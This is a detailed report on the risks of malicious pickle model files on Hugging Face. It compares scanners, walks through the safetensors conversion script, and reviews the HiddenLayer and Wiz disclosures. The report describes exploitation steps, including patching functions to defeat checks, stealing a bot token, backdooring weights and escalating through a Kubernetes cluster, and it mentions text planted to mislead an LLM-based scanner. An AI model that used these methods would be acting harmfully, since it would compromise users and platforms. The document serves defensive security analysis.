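The paper's summary overstates the result when it says the attacks evade ten scanners. Fickling flagged every attack, but it also flagged 94% of the harmless models, so its warnings meant little. Five of the ten were the scanners on Hugging Face, which the team tested by uploading a few samples. Four of them flagged none of the three basic attacks. The fifth, the hub's PickleScan, marked the first two kinds as suspicious and missed only the replaced function. The paper's 63% evasion rate for the replaced function is an average over the five very different tools in its table. PickleScan and ModelScan missed every such file, and Fickling missed none.

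These attacks also require more of the victim than an ordinary malicious pickle does. The victim has to install a package or download an extra file and, for the first two methods, turn off PyTorch's restricted loader. An attacker who can get a victim to install a package can already run code through the package itself. But some models come with lists of packages to install, and the team found 31 such lists among the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories on Hugging Face. A service that opens models using only libraries its operator has chosen is much less exposed than a person who follows the instructions on a model's page.

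Pradhan and colleagues said they would inform Hugging Face, PyTorch and Trail of Bits, and they report no reply. They also wrote patches for the restricted loader and Fickling that check whether someone has tampered with the installed Python libraries.

### The cost of flagging more

Fickling's results show that a scanner can catch nearly all malicious files if its users accept warnings on nearly every file. Qin and colleagues measured this trade-off on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files, comparing three existing scanners with their own, DITTO. DITTO follows a pickle's instructions without making the risky calls, picks out the steps that matter for security, and uses a language model to judge their purpose.

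| Scanner | Files it could scan (of 1,051) | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The percentages leave out files that a scanner failed to process, which makes the older scanners look better than they are. The malicious set included seven files that used hidden routes from Liu's study, and none of the three older scanners managed to scan any of them. So PickleScan missed at least seven of the 92 attacks, despite its 0% miss rate. ModelScan wrongly passed seven other files, so it missed at least 14 of 92, or about 15%.

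The false-alarm rates don't describe the whole hub either, because the team deliberately collected difficult files. Its harmless set included 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled "unsafe" and 685 for which the hub had no valid pickle-scan result. Each of the three older scanners flagged all 21 mislabelled files. Most of those were versions of YOLO, a popular object-detection model that uses `getattr`, the function in JFrog's example of a false alarm.

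DITTO raised far fewer false alarms because it looks at how a file uses such a function, but its results depend on the language model. It raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of these the language model described the file as harmless but then labelled it malicious. When GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, was substituted, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 attacks. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. An attacker might also put text in a pickle to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack in the only test of this, but one test is too few to show whether the method can work. DITTO took about four seconds per file on average, while the other scanners took about a fifth of a second.

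Different studies can also give very different figures for the same scanner. Ali and Case tested Fickling on a published collection with 84 malicious files and counted only two detections. Qin's team found that one of those files was harmless and counted nearly all of the other 83 as detected. PickleScan raised false alarms on 16 of 252 harmless files (6%) in Ali and Case's test, compared with 28.7% in Qin's larger set. Researchers have to decide whether a mild warning, a crash or an unreadable archive counts as a detection, and these choices can affect the results as much as the scanner does, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

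### How many pickles remain?

These gaps matter partly because people still share pickles. Qin's team looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of them. The team searched for 13 file extensions that can indicate a pickle and found 10,125 candidate files. It counted 8,859 as pickles because they had a valid result from the hub's pickle scan, then checked the remaining 1,266 itself and confirmed another 685.

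Of these repositories, 9.3% contained at least one file that can require a program to load a pickle. The paper describes them as relying on pickle, but the count doesn't establish that, because a repository may also offer the same model in safetensors. The figure also leaves out older and less popular repositories. It isn't comparable with the 59% that Casey's team found in 2024, which was a share of files rather than repositories and included formats other than pickle. One repository can hold many pickle files, and the average here was about ten.

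New and popular models still use pickle, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. The most popular repository with a pickle file had 7.2 million downloads a month. The hub's scan labelled 5,840 of the files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The team inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and the 685 without a valid result, and found them all harmless. They did not inspect the "safe" and "caution" files in the same way, so there could still be a malicious file among them.

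### Attacks in the wild

Ali and Case provide the best recent evidence on real uploads. Their scanner, ModelShield, loads and runs a model and records which system calls each step causes. They scanned 105,000 models with it, all uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 2,600. They found none among 40,000 models from two other hubs, ModelScope and Kaggle.

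Only two of the 41 were what the paper calls real-world malware. People also upload malicious-looking models as experiments, demonstrations or jokes. Of the 84 files mentioned above, 16 did nothing worse than print a message. A count of "malicious models" can therefore greatly overstate the number of serious attempts to break into computers.

The static scanners did better on these 41 models than on most of the purpose-built attacks. ModelAudit caught 38, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. ModelShield's score of 41 isn't informative, because the set consists of the models it had found. To check for other malicious models, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on a sample of 10,000 models and inspected everything they flagged. Eight models were malicious, and ModelShield had caught only five of them. The other 557 flags, almost 99% of the total, were false alarms. This supports JFrog's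 similar estimate from 2025.

One of the two pieces of real malware used a loading route that Liu's team had described seven months earlier. Its page advertised a language model that should have been about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10 kilobytes. When loaded, it tried to give an outside machine control of a command line. None of the hub's scanners flagged it for three days, and in that time it was downloaded 108 times. Hugging Face removed it within two days of hearing from the researchers. Ali and Case believe this was the first documented use of that loading route in a real attack.

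The total number of attacks is unknown because counts of discovered attacks leave out those that every scanner missed. Download counts don't show how much harm an attack did, because some downloads may come from automated programs and some people never load what they download. Attackers also use formats other than pickle. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models with a combined 2,428 downloads.

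### What a clean scan is worth

The low rate of malicious uploads is much more reassuring for someone who downloads a well-known model than for an operator whose service opens any file a stranger submits. Before submitting a file, an attacker can test it on the same open-source scanners the operator uses, and if it triggers a warning, change it and try again. The attacker needs only one gap, so the operator can learn little about the chance of a break-in from a scanner's average success rate.

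A scan is still worth running because it usually takes between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, and it stops people who reuse known attacks. But refusing every flagged file would turn away many legitimate models and still not make the rest safe. The operator should expect that a malicious file will eventually pass the scan and run its code. A clean result therefore doesn't make it safe to load a pickle on a machine that also holds a write token, another user's files or a connection to the company's internal network.

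## How does a conversion service turn a pickle file into safetensors?

A conversion service loads the pickle file, which rebuilds the model's tensors in memory, and then writes those tensors to a safetensors file. Unlike scanning, which leaves a risky file unchanged, conversion replaces it with one that has no instructions to run. However, loading the pickle runs any code hidden in it, so the service takes on that risk instead of the user.

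Hugging Face's service is a Space named Convert, which the company's *Convert weights to safetensors* recommends as the easiest way to convert a model already on the hub. The Space runs a Python script, `convert.py`. People can also run the script on their own computers, where they first see a warning that it "will unpickle a pickled file, which is inherently unsafe". In the same warning, Hugging Face suggests that people who don't trust a file use the Space or another hosted service instead.

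### The steps in the script

In about September 2023, Hugging Face's script did the following:

1. It fetched the list of files in the repository. If the list included a safetensors file, or someone had already opened a pull request to add one, the script stopped.
2. It downloaded the PyTorch file to a temporary folder.
3. It loaded the file with `torch.load`, PyTorch's standard loading function.
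4. It looked for tensors that shared memory and kept one name for each group.
5. It wrote the remaining tensors to a new file with `save_file`, a function of the safetensors library.
6. It compared the sizes of the old and new files.
7. It loaded the new file and compared each tensor with the one still in memory.
8. If the model was made for the `transformers` library, the script did a test run of the finished model.
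9. It opened a pull request containing the new file and deleted the temporary folder.

Hugging Face may have changed some details before the security company HiddenLayer disclosed its findings in February 2024, but HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* describes the same unrestricted use of `torch.load` and the same size check.

The third step is the dangerous one because the script, unlike later versions, did not turn on the restricted loader in `torch.load`, so the pickle could call any function available on the machine. The only option the script set put the tensors in main memory rather than on a graphics card.

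Large models often come in several files, along with an index that lists which file holds each tensor. The script converted these files one at a time and wrote a new index for the safetensors versions. For models made for other libraries, it tried to convert every file ending in .bin or .ckpt. If a file failed, the script recorded the error and continued with the next, so a pull request might contain only some of the model's files.

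Files saved partway through training often also hold information about the training run, with the weights stored in an entry named "state_dict". When the script found this entry, it kept only the entry's contents.

### Tensors that share memory

Two tensor names can refer to the same numbers. Many language models, for example, use one large table both to represent input words and to score possible next words. A PyTorch file can store that table once under two names, but a safetensors file gives each tensor its own range of bytes, so it would have held the table twice if the script had written both names.

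To avoid this, the script looked up the memory address where each tensor's numbers began. It treated tensors with the same starting address as duplicates, kept the first name and deleted the others. This works when the tensors are identical, but tensors of different lengths can start at the same address. For example, one tensor might hold the numbers 1 to 5 and another 1 to 9, both read from the same block of memory. If the shorter tensor came first, the script deleted the longer one, and the numbers 6 to 9 were lost.

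The method could also miss shared memory. In PyTorch's example from earlier, one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and the other holds the even ones. The second tensor starts one number later, so it has a different address, and the script would have kept both. Safetensors needs each tensor in one unbroken run, but the even numbers are spread out in memory, so the script would have copied them into a separate run. The new file would have held 13 numbers instead of nine.

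Hugging Face had replaced this method by March 2026. The newer script keeps a tensor that covers the whole block of memory and records the deleted names in the safetensors header. If several tensors share a block and none of them covers all of it, the script does not convert the model.

Users of the Space had reported problems on Hugging Face, including a pull request with a missing weight and a Llama 2 model whose output changed after conversion. Their reports don't establish that the handling of shared memory caused these problems.

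### What the checks could catch

The size check calculated how much the file had grown:

(new size − old size) / old size

If the result was above 0.01, the script stopped with an error. A model that grew from 1,000 to 1,020 megabytes would fail the check, because it had grown by 2%. If it shrank to 200 megabytes, the result would be −0.8 and the model would pass. The check therefore rejected only files that had grown by more than 1%, although the error message and HiddenLayer's description both refer to a size difference of more than 1%.

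Conversion can legitimately shrink a file. A PyTorch file saved from a slice of a tensor can contain the whole tensor, and conversion removes the excess. Dropping extra training information also makes the file smaller. The check could catch shared tensors that the script had written more than once, but it could not detect a file that had lost most of its weights, because it allowed files to shrink.

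The script then ran a stricter check. It loaded the new file and required each tensor to have the same shape and exactly the same numbers as the tensor in memory. But it had already deleted the names it considered duplicates, so it compared only the remaining tensors. If it had deleted the longer tensor in the example above, this check would still have passed.

The comparison also used the tensors that the pickle produced during loading, so it could confirm that the script had copied them correctly, but not that they were the weights the model's owner meant to share.

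The last check was for `transformers` models. The script downloaded the model's settings, loaded the model twice and compared the warnings from the two loads. It then gave both copies the same made-up input and compared their outputs. The input depended on what the model accepted:

- a text model received the token numbers 0 to 9
- an image model received a random picture of 224 by 224 pixels
- a sound model received a sequence of 1,000 numbers.

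The names in the code show that the developers meant to compare the original PyTorch model with the safetensors version. But the two loading commands were identical and read from the same folder, so the script compared one version with itself. This was presumably the safetensors version, because `transformers` loads safetensors weights when they are available, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*.

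The test could still catch a new file that didn't load or a model that crashed when it ran. It may also have caught some missing weights by accident, because the library typically fills them in with random numbers, which would differ between the two copies and could change their outputs. But if both copies had the same wrong weights, their outputs would match and the test would pass. Hugging Face had dropped the test by June 2024.

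### Why a hostile file could defeat the checks

All of these checks ran in the same Python process that had just loaded the untrusted pickle. A process is a running program with its own memory, and any Python code running in it can usually change the program's other functions.

Python looks up a function by name each time a program calls it, so code in a pickle can make that name refer to a different function before the conversion script calls it. When the script checks the file's size, it runs the attacker's replacement, which can report no problem. HiddenLayer defeated the size check this way.

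Hostile code could also defeat the other checks by replacing the functions they relied on. It could make the function that wrote the new file save different weights, and make the function that compared the tensors report a perfect match. The checks were useful against bugs and unusual models, but they gave no assurance about a file designed to attack the service.

Running the checks in a separate process would make them harder to tamper with. That process could confirm that the new file is valid safetensors and that its tensors have the expected names and shapes. But to confirm that the tensors' values are correct, it would also have to read the original file without trusting the process that loaded it.

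The web form that accepted requests ran in this process too. Hugging Face's code for the form calls the conversion function directly instead of starting a new process for each model. It converts one model at a time, with a queue for up to ten requests. When the program starts, it reads the access token for SFconvertbot, the Hugging Face account that proposes the converted files, so the token was already in the process when an untrusted pickle ran.

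### Who requested a conversion and who proposed it

Anyone could request a conversion of any public model. HiddenLayer found that a person only had to enter the repository's name. The owner then received a pull request they had not asked for.

The first version of the form worked differently. It required an access token from the person making the request, and Hugging Face's code used that token to open the pull request. Hugging Face replaced this version in about November 2023, judging by the file history in Hugging Face's *safetensors/convert*. The new version uses the bot's token for all public models and asks for a personal token only for private ones:

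| Version of the form | Model | Token the service uses | Name on the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about November 2023 | Public or private | The requester's | The requester |
| Since then | Public | The bot's | SFconvertbot |
| Since then | Private | The requester's | The requester |

After this change, the instructions above the form still told everyone to paste in a token. When the service converted a public model, it still reported that it had opened the pull request "using your token".

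The change let people convert a public model without handing over a token. It also meant that every proposal for a public model came from the same official account, whoever had requested it. An owner who received one could reasonably assume that Hugging Face's software had produced the file. According to HiddenLayer, the account had made 42,657 contributions by February 2024, which means many owners had seen its proposals before.

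The name on a pull request shows only which token the program used. If an attacker's code changed the weights during conversion, SFconvertbot would still propose the altered file with its usual message. The owner would have trouble spotting the change, because a model file contains millions or billions of numbers, too many to check by eye.

A read token would have kept the bot from changing other people's repositories directly, but anyone who stole it could still have proposed changes in the bot's name. According to the form's instructions, read access is enough to open a pull request.

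Private models carried a different risk because the conversion process received the requester's own token. Hostile code still running from an earlier conversion could steal the token and, if it was an ordinary read token, use it to download the requester's other private models.

### Use before the owner accepts

A file proposed in an ordinary pull request has no effect until the repository's owner accepts it, but the bot's files could be used sooner. In *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model*, SFconvertbot told one model's owner that the widgets on the model's page, boxes where visitors can try out the model, would run the new file even if nobody merged it. The bot presented this as a way to make sure the file worked, and said the owner could ignore the pull request.

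If the widgets worked as the message described, someone trying out a model could receive output from the proposed weights even if the model's owner had ignored the proposal and never looked at them. The message was still in the script in March 2026.

People could also download an unmerged file on purpose, because Hugging Face keeps proposed changes on a branch of the original repository. In *How to refer to a model in a pull request?*, a user asks how to load a 19-billion-parameter model from an SFconvertbot pull request that the owner had not yet merged. The reply links to Hugging Face's download guide.

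In late 2023 the developers of `transformers` made the library do this automatically. Hugging Face's *Make using safetensors files automated* describes what happens when a program insists on safetensors but the repository has no such file:

1. The library looks for an open pull request that contains one.
2. If it finds a suitable pull request, it loads the weights from there.
3. If not, it sends a request to the Convert Space and waits for the conversion to finish.
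4. It then loads the weights from the new pull request.

The first version skipped gated repositories, where people must meet the owner's conditions before they can download anything.

Automatic conversion made it safer for a researcher to use a model available only as a pickle. The pickle ran in Hugging Face's Space, and the researcher's computer opened only the safetensors file. An ordinary attack on whoever loaded the pickle therefore couldn't reach the researcher's documents and passwords.

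In exchange, the researcher has to trust the Space to produce the right weights. The model's owner may not know the pull request exists, and the researcher may not notice the weights came from one. An attacker who controlled the Space could therefore reach users without any owner accepting a change.

The library's developers anticipated that a stranger could propose bad weights under the title that the library looks for, since anyone can open a pull request on a public repository. The library checks whether SFconvertbot opened the pull request and requests a new conversion if someone else did. According to a comment in the code, this check is meant to prevent security breaches. It doesn't protect against an attacker who has stolen the bot's token or tampered with the Space, because the pull request would then come from SFconvertbot.

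For private models, the service opens the pull request with the user's own token, so the library accepts pull requests from accounts other than SFconvertbot. The library sends the token to the Space along with the model's name, so a user may share a token with the service without visiting its web page.

Once an owner accepts the pull request, programs that had been loading the old pickle can start using the converted file without any change to their code, because `transformers` loads safetensors weights when a repository has them. This was the purpose of the service, and it meant that accepting one pull request could change the weights for everyone who downloaded the latest version of the model.

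Automatic conversion continued after the 2024 disclosure. Library code that appears to date from the version 5 series still checks for a pull request from SFconvertbot, requests a conversion if it doesn't find one, and loads the result. The Space was still running in March 2026, and Hugging Face had updated the conversion script about two months earlier. The developers may have changed or removed automatic conversion by version 5.22.2, which Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) lists under November 6, 2026.

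## What did the 2024 disclosure show about Hugging Face's conversion service?

In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a stranger could run code inside Hugging Face's conversion service by asking it to convert a malicious model. The code could contact a computer outside Hugging Face and could access the token for the service's bot, SFconvertbot. HiddenLayer went no further, so the worst outcomes it described are inferences. Auditors had told Hugging Face about the underlying weakness almost a year earlier.

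### The warning from 2023

Hugging Face and its partners had hired Trail of Bits to audit the safetensors library, and two consultants reviewed the code for a week in March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) listed ten findings. The eighth was that the script for converting PyTorch files was "vulnerable to arbitrary code execution" because it used `torch.load` without restrictions. In the report's example, an attacker uploads a malicious PyTorch model and can run code on the hub when the hub converts it. HiddenLayer later carried out much the same attack.

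The auditors considered the flaw easy to exploit, but they left its severity "undetermined" because they did not know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the hub, or what protected the system if it did. The conversion service was already running. Casey, Damian and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, date its first recorded conversion to November 7, 2022. But the severity was still undetermined in the final audit report of May 3, 2023, five weeks after Trail of Bits delivered its draft.

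Dahlgren and colleagues recommended that Hugging Face first warn users not to run the script on untrusted files. In the long term, they wanted the company to turn on the restricted loader if possible, or else remove the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and in April the auditors marked the finding as resolved.

That fix helped people who ran the script on their own computers, but it did not protect the hosted service, whose web form bypassed the prompt. Since the prompt recommended the Space for untrusted files, Hugging Face was directing users to upload the most suspicious files to a server that ran the same unsafe code.

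Hugging Face did this on purpose and explained why in *What is safetensors ?*, a page from the manual of Diffusers, its library for generating images. If a file contained anything bad, the company wrote, the problem would be on the hub instead of the user's computer, and "we're equipped with dealing with it". Moving a risky task from a personal laptop to an isolated server is sensible, as long as the server holds nothing an attacker wants.

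The auditors' other findings mostly concerned the format and the library that reads it. Missing checks allowed polyglot files, and the rules for the header were so vague that two programs could read one file as two different models. Hugging Face fixed or documented these problems, except that it continued to allow tensors of size zero because PyTorch and other libraries produce them.

EleutherAI's public summary of the audit said that the auditors had found no critical flaw. This was true of the safetensors library, but the summary did not mention the conversion script. Readers who did not open the linked full report would not have learned that the script could run an attacker's code.

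### What HiddenLayer tested

HiddenLayer published its research on February 21, 2024. The researchers were Eoin Wickens and Kasimir Schulz, according to The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Vulnerability* (2024).

The researchers first tested a local copy of the conversion service on AlexNet, an older image-recognition model, to which they had added an instruction to print a short message. The message appeared, which showed that the conversion script had run their code, but the script's size check then rejected the file. They blamed the added code, which is puzzling because extra code enlarges the original file and the published check rejects only files that grow during conversion. They then had the model's code disable the check.

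The researchers then submitted the altered model to the real service, and SFconvertbot opened a pull request on their repository. This suggested that their code had also run on Hugging Face's machine, since the same check had stopped the conversion on their own machine.

Next they looked for the bot's credentials. The service's public code showed that it kept the token in an environment variable. The bot opened its pull requests from the container that loaded the models, so the token had to be available there.

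To find out whether an attacker could send the token elsewhere, HiddenLayer's researchers set up their own web address and had a malicious model send it a request. The request arrived, so the container could reach an address outside Hugging Face, although it only needed access to Hugging Face's own systems to download models and open pull requests. An attacker could have included the token in such a request. HiddenLayer says its researchers did not do so and ended the investigation once they had confirmed their findings.

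The researchers also tested whether changes made by one malicious model would persist for the next user. They used their own Space, built with Gradio, the library behind the conversion service's web form. Their program ran any Python code they typed in, as a stand-in for loading a pickle, and included a function that always returned "Hello world!". They replaced that function with one that returned a different response, refreshed the page and entered a harmless request. The new response appeared, so the Space had not restarted and the change had persisted.

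This is good evidence about how Spaces worked at the time, but only indirect evidence about the conversion service. The live service probably behaved the same way, since it ran on the same platform and converted every model in one long-running process, but the researchers did not test this by changing the service and then converting a second model. *Malice in Chains*, a HiddenLayer conference presentation by Janus, Bonner and Wickens, describes the method as overwriting the bot's code in memory. A restart would therefore have removed the changes, though an attacker could have submitted the malicious model again.

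The evidence for each part of the attack is as follows:

| What an attacker could do | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Run code during a conversion | Shown on the live service |
| Send a request to an outside address | Shown on the live service |
| Read the bot's token | Inferred from the service's public code |
| Make a change that affects later requests | Tested in the researchers' own Space |
| Open pull requests with the stolen token | Inferred |
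| Alter a model that someone else converts | Inferred |
| Take a token that someone else enters | Inferred |

HiddenLayer did not report breaking out of the container. The isolation may have worked as intended, and HiddenLayer thought most of the risk fell on the hub's users and repositories rather than on Hugging Face. An attacker did not need to break out, because the token, the network connection and other people's conversions were all inside the container.

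### Impersonating the bot

Anyone with the stolen token could have opened pull requests as SFconvertbot on any public repository, from any computer, for as long as the token remained valid. Instead of safetensors files, an attacker could have proposed a new pickle or a program for users to run, under the name of an official Hugging Face account. Repositories with an existing conversion would also have been exposed, because an attacker using the token directly could have ignored the service's rule against converting a model twice.

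HiddenLayer expected owners to accept such proposals, and wrote that they already accepted the bot's changes "without dispute". It pointed to a Google repository whose owner had merged the bot's pull request but rejected someone else's edit to the description. Later data suggest this was not typical. Casey and colleagues studied 43,596 pull requests from the conversion tool and found that owners had merged only 13.9%, while 83.5% were still open. Of those made by Hugging Face's own staff, 93% had been merged.

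The researchers also read the 27 pull requests with at least two comments from people. A common concern was whether the converted file worked properly, and some owners reported files that were corrupt or gave worse results. Their tests might catch a model broken by accident, but they would probably miss a backdoor, a change to the weights that makes the model misbehave only on certain inputs.

In one of these discussions, an owner questioned the point of safetensors. Hugging Face's developers replied that an attacker with someone's write credentials could change the weights that everyone else was using. HiddenLayer described a similar danger, in which the attacker would get the credentials from Hugging Face's own conversion service.

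The low merge rate offers less protection than it seems to, because `transformers` can load the bot's unmerged files. An attacker could therefore have reached some users through proposals that the owners ignored. The merge rate rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, so it doesn't show that owners lost confidence after the disclosure.

### Altering other people's conversions

An attacker could also have stayed inside the service and changed the models other people submitted by replacing the function that writes the new safetensors file. This function was HiddenLayer's intended target. Neither the person who requested the conversion nor the model's owner would have seen anything unusual.

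The altered file would still be valid safetensors, so any harm would come from the model's behaviour. HiddenLayer suggests that an attacker could make the model less accurate, replace it with another or add a backdoor, for example to get past a facial-recognition system.

With this method, the service itself would have delivered the altered file, so the attacker would not have needed to steal the token or contact an outside server. The attacker could also have requested a conversion of any public model that did not already have a safetensors version, instead of waiting for a popular model to appear.

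### Taking users' tokens

Malicious code left behind by an earlier conversion could have copied the token that a user entered to convert a private model. HiddenLayer wrote that an attacker could then have viewed every private model and dataset the user could access, and compromised the user's repository, though changing the repository directly would have required a write token.

Some people who converted public models may also have been exposed, because the form still had outdated instructions to paste in a token.

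HiddenLayer overstated its evidence for this risk in a press release, *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* (2024), where it wrote that anyone who had entered a token for a private repository was "liable to have had their token stolen". Its researchers had good reason to think that theft was possible, but no evidence that it had happened to anyone. The method also relied on malicious code surviving from one conversion to the next, and they had tested this only in their own Space.

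### What the figures measure

HiddenLayer gave three figures to convey the scale of the problem, and each is easy to misread.

The first is SFconvertbot's 42,657 contributions, which HiddenLayer called "pull requests" in its press release. They include proposals that owners never accepted. If owners merged them at the rate that Casey and colleagues found, about 6,000 had been merged. Casey and colleagues also report that the bot account came into use in March 2023, earlier than the Space's file history suggests. If so, the bot made these contributions over about 11 months.

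Google and Microsoft together had 905 models on their public profiles on the hub. HiddenLayer found that both companies had accepted the bot's changes for some of these models, but it didn't say how many. At most 905 of their models were therefore at risk from an accepted conversion, and probably far fewer.

The largest figure, 16,342,855, is a count of downloads in one month. HiddenLayer took the ten most downloaded models from each of the two companies and added up the downloads of those that had accepted a change from the bot. One Google image model accounted for 3,836,972 of them. The total gives a fair idea of how far altered models could spread, since a single merged pull request can affect millions of downloads, but it doesn't show how many people were at risk, because automated programs can download the same model many times.

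None of the figures counts models that an attacker had altered. HiddenLayer reported no altered models and saw no sign of tampering in the Google model. But it asked whether someone might already have exploited the weakness, and it advised owners to check their repositories for altered weights.

Owners who still have their original PyTorch files can check the bot's version by converting the original again in a safe environment and using a program to compare every tensor. In a sample of older repositories, Casey and colleagues found that 98.7% of those that had used the conversion tool still had these files. A mismatch would show which files need a closer look, but it would not prove an attack, because the conversion script also had ordinary bugs.

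HiddenLayer sells model scanners and promoted them in the press release, so it had a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. This matters more for the claims about "millions of users" than for the technical findings, because Trail of Bits had independently identified the same unsafe call and anyone could read the script.

HiddenLayer's advice to scan models before using them also favoured its own products. A scan would not have reliably protected the service, because an attacker can prepare a file that gets past it. HiddenLayer's more useful advice was that untrusted code, even in a sandbox, should not run in the same application that provides an important community service.

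### How Hugging Face responded

HiddenLayer says it contacted Hugging Face before publishing, to give the company time to shut down the service or add safeguards. It does not give the date of contact or describe a reply. The Hacker News and TechRadar's *AI models could be attacked, flawed by this Hugging Face security issue* covered the research about a week later without quoting Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's closest thing to a public response to HiddenLayer's findings was an April 2024 blog post about separate research by the security company Wiz. The post refers to "other recent publications by security researchers about Hugging Face" that involved pickle, but it does not name HiddenLayer or mention the conversion service. Hugging Face listed its general measures against malicious pickles, including documentation, automated scanning, warning labels and stronger separation of the systems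 that use models. It also wrote that it had resolved all the issues related to Wiz's exploit, but made no such statement about HiddenLayer's findings.

The conversion script is better evidence of what Hugging Face did. A user's June 9, 2024 duplicate of the Space already loaded files with PyTorch's restricted loader, as Trail of Bits had recommended in March 2023. The user could have added this setting, but a later version of Hugging Face's own script has the same line. The company therefore probably made the change by early June 2024, which was more than three months after the disclosure.

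In March 2025, Hugging Face's file listing for the duplicate showed that the script was last edited "about 1 year" earlier. This suggests early 2024, but is too imprecise to establish whether Hugging Face acted before or after HiddenLayer published.

Casey and colleagues found 131 conversions in one day, around March 27, 2024, among the repositories in their sample. They suspected that Hugging Face had just released a version of the tool that fixed the problem, but they found no firm evidence. A fix would not obviously cause a sudden burst of conversions, and one organisation converting many of its models at once could have produced the same spike.

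The restricted loader should stop the attack that HiddenLayer demonstrated, because a pickle can no longer call arbitrary functions. Hugging Face has kept the prompt's advice to use the hosted Space for untrusted files, and the loader makes that advice more reasonable.

The newer script still opens the untrusted file in the same process that holds the token for creating the pull request. An attacker who got past the restricted loader could again reach that token. Hugging Face did not say in its April post whether it had replaced the bot's old token, limited the service's outgoing connections or checked earlier conversions for tampering, so owners who accepted one before the change have no public assurance that anyone has checked the file.

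## Has the same weakness appeared in other hub services?

Yes, it has appeared in at least two other Hugging Face services. In April 2024 the cloud security company Wiz showed that a malicious model could give an outsider access to the secrets of a computing cluster shared by many customers. In July 2026 an attacker started with a malicious dataset and gained administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's internal clusters. Wiz and the 2026 attacker both moved from the container into the surrounding systems, while HiddenLayer had stopped after confirming that its code ran inside the conversion service and could contact an outside address.

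### A private model on a shared service

Hugging Face lets people try a model without downloading it. In 2024 it did this through the Inference API, which loaded the chosen model on the company's machines, ran it on the user's input and returned the output. It also accepted models that users had uploaded, so a stranger could choose which file those machines loaded.

The researchers at Wiz changed the pickle in a copy of GPT-2, an older language model, so that any machine that loaded it would connect to theirs and give them a command line. They then uploaded the copy as a private model and asked the Inference API for a prediction. The connection arrived, which showed that the service had loaded the pickle without restrictions and that the container could reach the internet.

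Opening a new connection for every test was inconvenient, so the researchers made another version of the model. When it loaded, it replaced a few functions in Hugging Face's code that handled the model's output. The altered model answered normal questions normally but ran a command when the input contained a keyword the researchers had chosen. HiddenLayer had used a similar technique to disable the conversion script's size check. The service returned the command's results as if they were the model's answer, so the attacker could have received them without an outgoing connection, even if the container's internet access had been blocked.

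Hugging Face had a pickle scanner, but Wiz reports that users could still run pickles Hugging Face had deemed dangerous, because so many people depended on the format. Wiz does not say which label its own model received.

### From the container to the cluster

The researchers soon noticed that their code was running in a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud. Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines called nodes. Each node runs many pods, which are small groups of containers. A node has its own identity in the cluster, with broader rights than an ordinary pod needs.

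The researchers used that identity as follows:

1. From their pod, they sent a request to the metadata service, a cloud address from which a machine can read its own credentials. The reply contained the node's credentials.
2. To use these in Kubernetes, they needed the cluster's name. They guessed a few times without success. But the node's credentials also allowed them to list machines in the cloud account, and a label on those machines contained the name.
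3. They generated a Kubernetes token that gave them the role of a node.
4. With this token they listed all the pods in the cluster, looked up their own, and read the secrets associated with it.

The steps Wiz describes are ordinary requests to services that the pod should not have been able to use, although Wiz's introduction attributes the result to "container escape techniques", which may suggest a flaw in the software that separates containers. Wiz calls the pod's access a fairly common misconfiguration, or insecure default, in Amazon's Kubernetes service, and had already built the trick into a public hacking exercise.

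Wiz wrote that it could have reached other customers' models but does not report opening any, so that claim is an inference, like HiddenLayer's claims about altered conversions. Wiz had stronger evidence for its inference, though, because it had obtained and used credentials and had read secrets that would have let it move further through the cluster.

Wiz recommended closing the route with a setting that limits how far the metadata service's replies can travel, so that they reach the node but not its pods.

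### The build step behind Spaces

Wiz also examined Spaces, where users supply a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building and starting a container. The researchers first put their code in the instruction that starts the finished application. It ran, but they found the environment "quite restrictive and isolated". They then moved the code to an instruction that Hugging Face runs earlier, while building the application.

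The build machine was connected to an internal registry that stored finished container images (the packaged files from which containers start). The registry also held other customers' images, and its permissions were so loose that the researchers could download or overwrite all of them. An attacker could have replaced another customer's application with an altered copy, which Hugging Face would then have run under that customer's name.

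The mistake here was similar, although no model file was involved. Hugging Face had isolated the stage where it expected users' code to run, but the build stage also ran users' code and had write access to other people's work.

### Hugging Face's reply to Wiz

In the blog post mentioned earlier, Hugging Face said it had resolved the issues. It also began using Wiz's products, which check for known vulnerabilities and insecure cloud settings, and built its own tools on top of them to fix some problems automatically, mostly in Spaces. Wiz said a yearly penetration test, in which hired testers attack a system, was under way to confirm the repairs. Neither company published what had changed in the Inference API. They announced the findings and their partnership together, so outsiders could rely only on statements from two business partners that the repairs were complete.

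The post also explains why Hugging Face kept running pickles. The company saw three options: ban the format, do nothing, or allow it and reduce the risk. It chose the third "for now", although it called this a burden on its engineering and security teams. It also complained that large technology and security companies had contributed little to a solution, and warned that pickle might lose support in the near future. That has not happened. Qin and colleagues found pickles in popular repositories created as late as mid-2026, so Hugging Face has had to protect its services from them for much longer than the warning implied.

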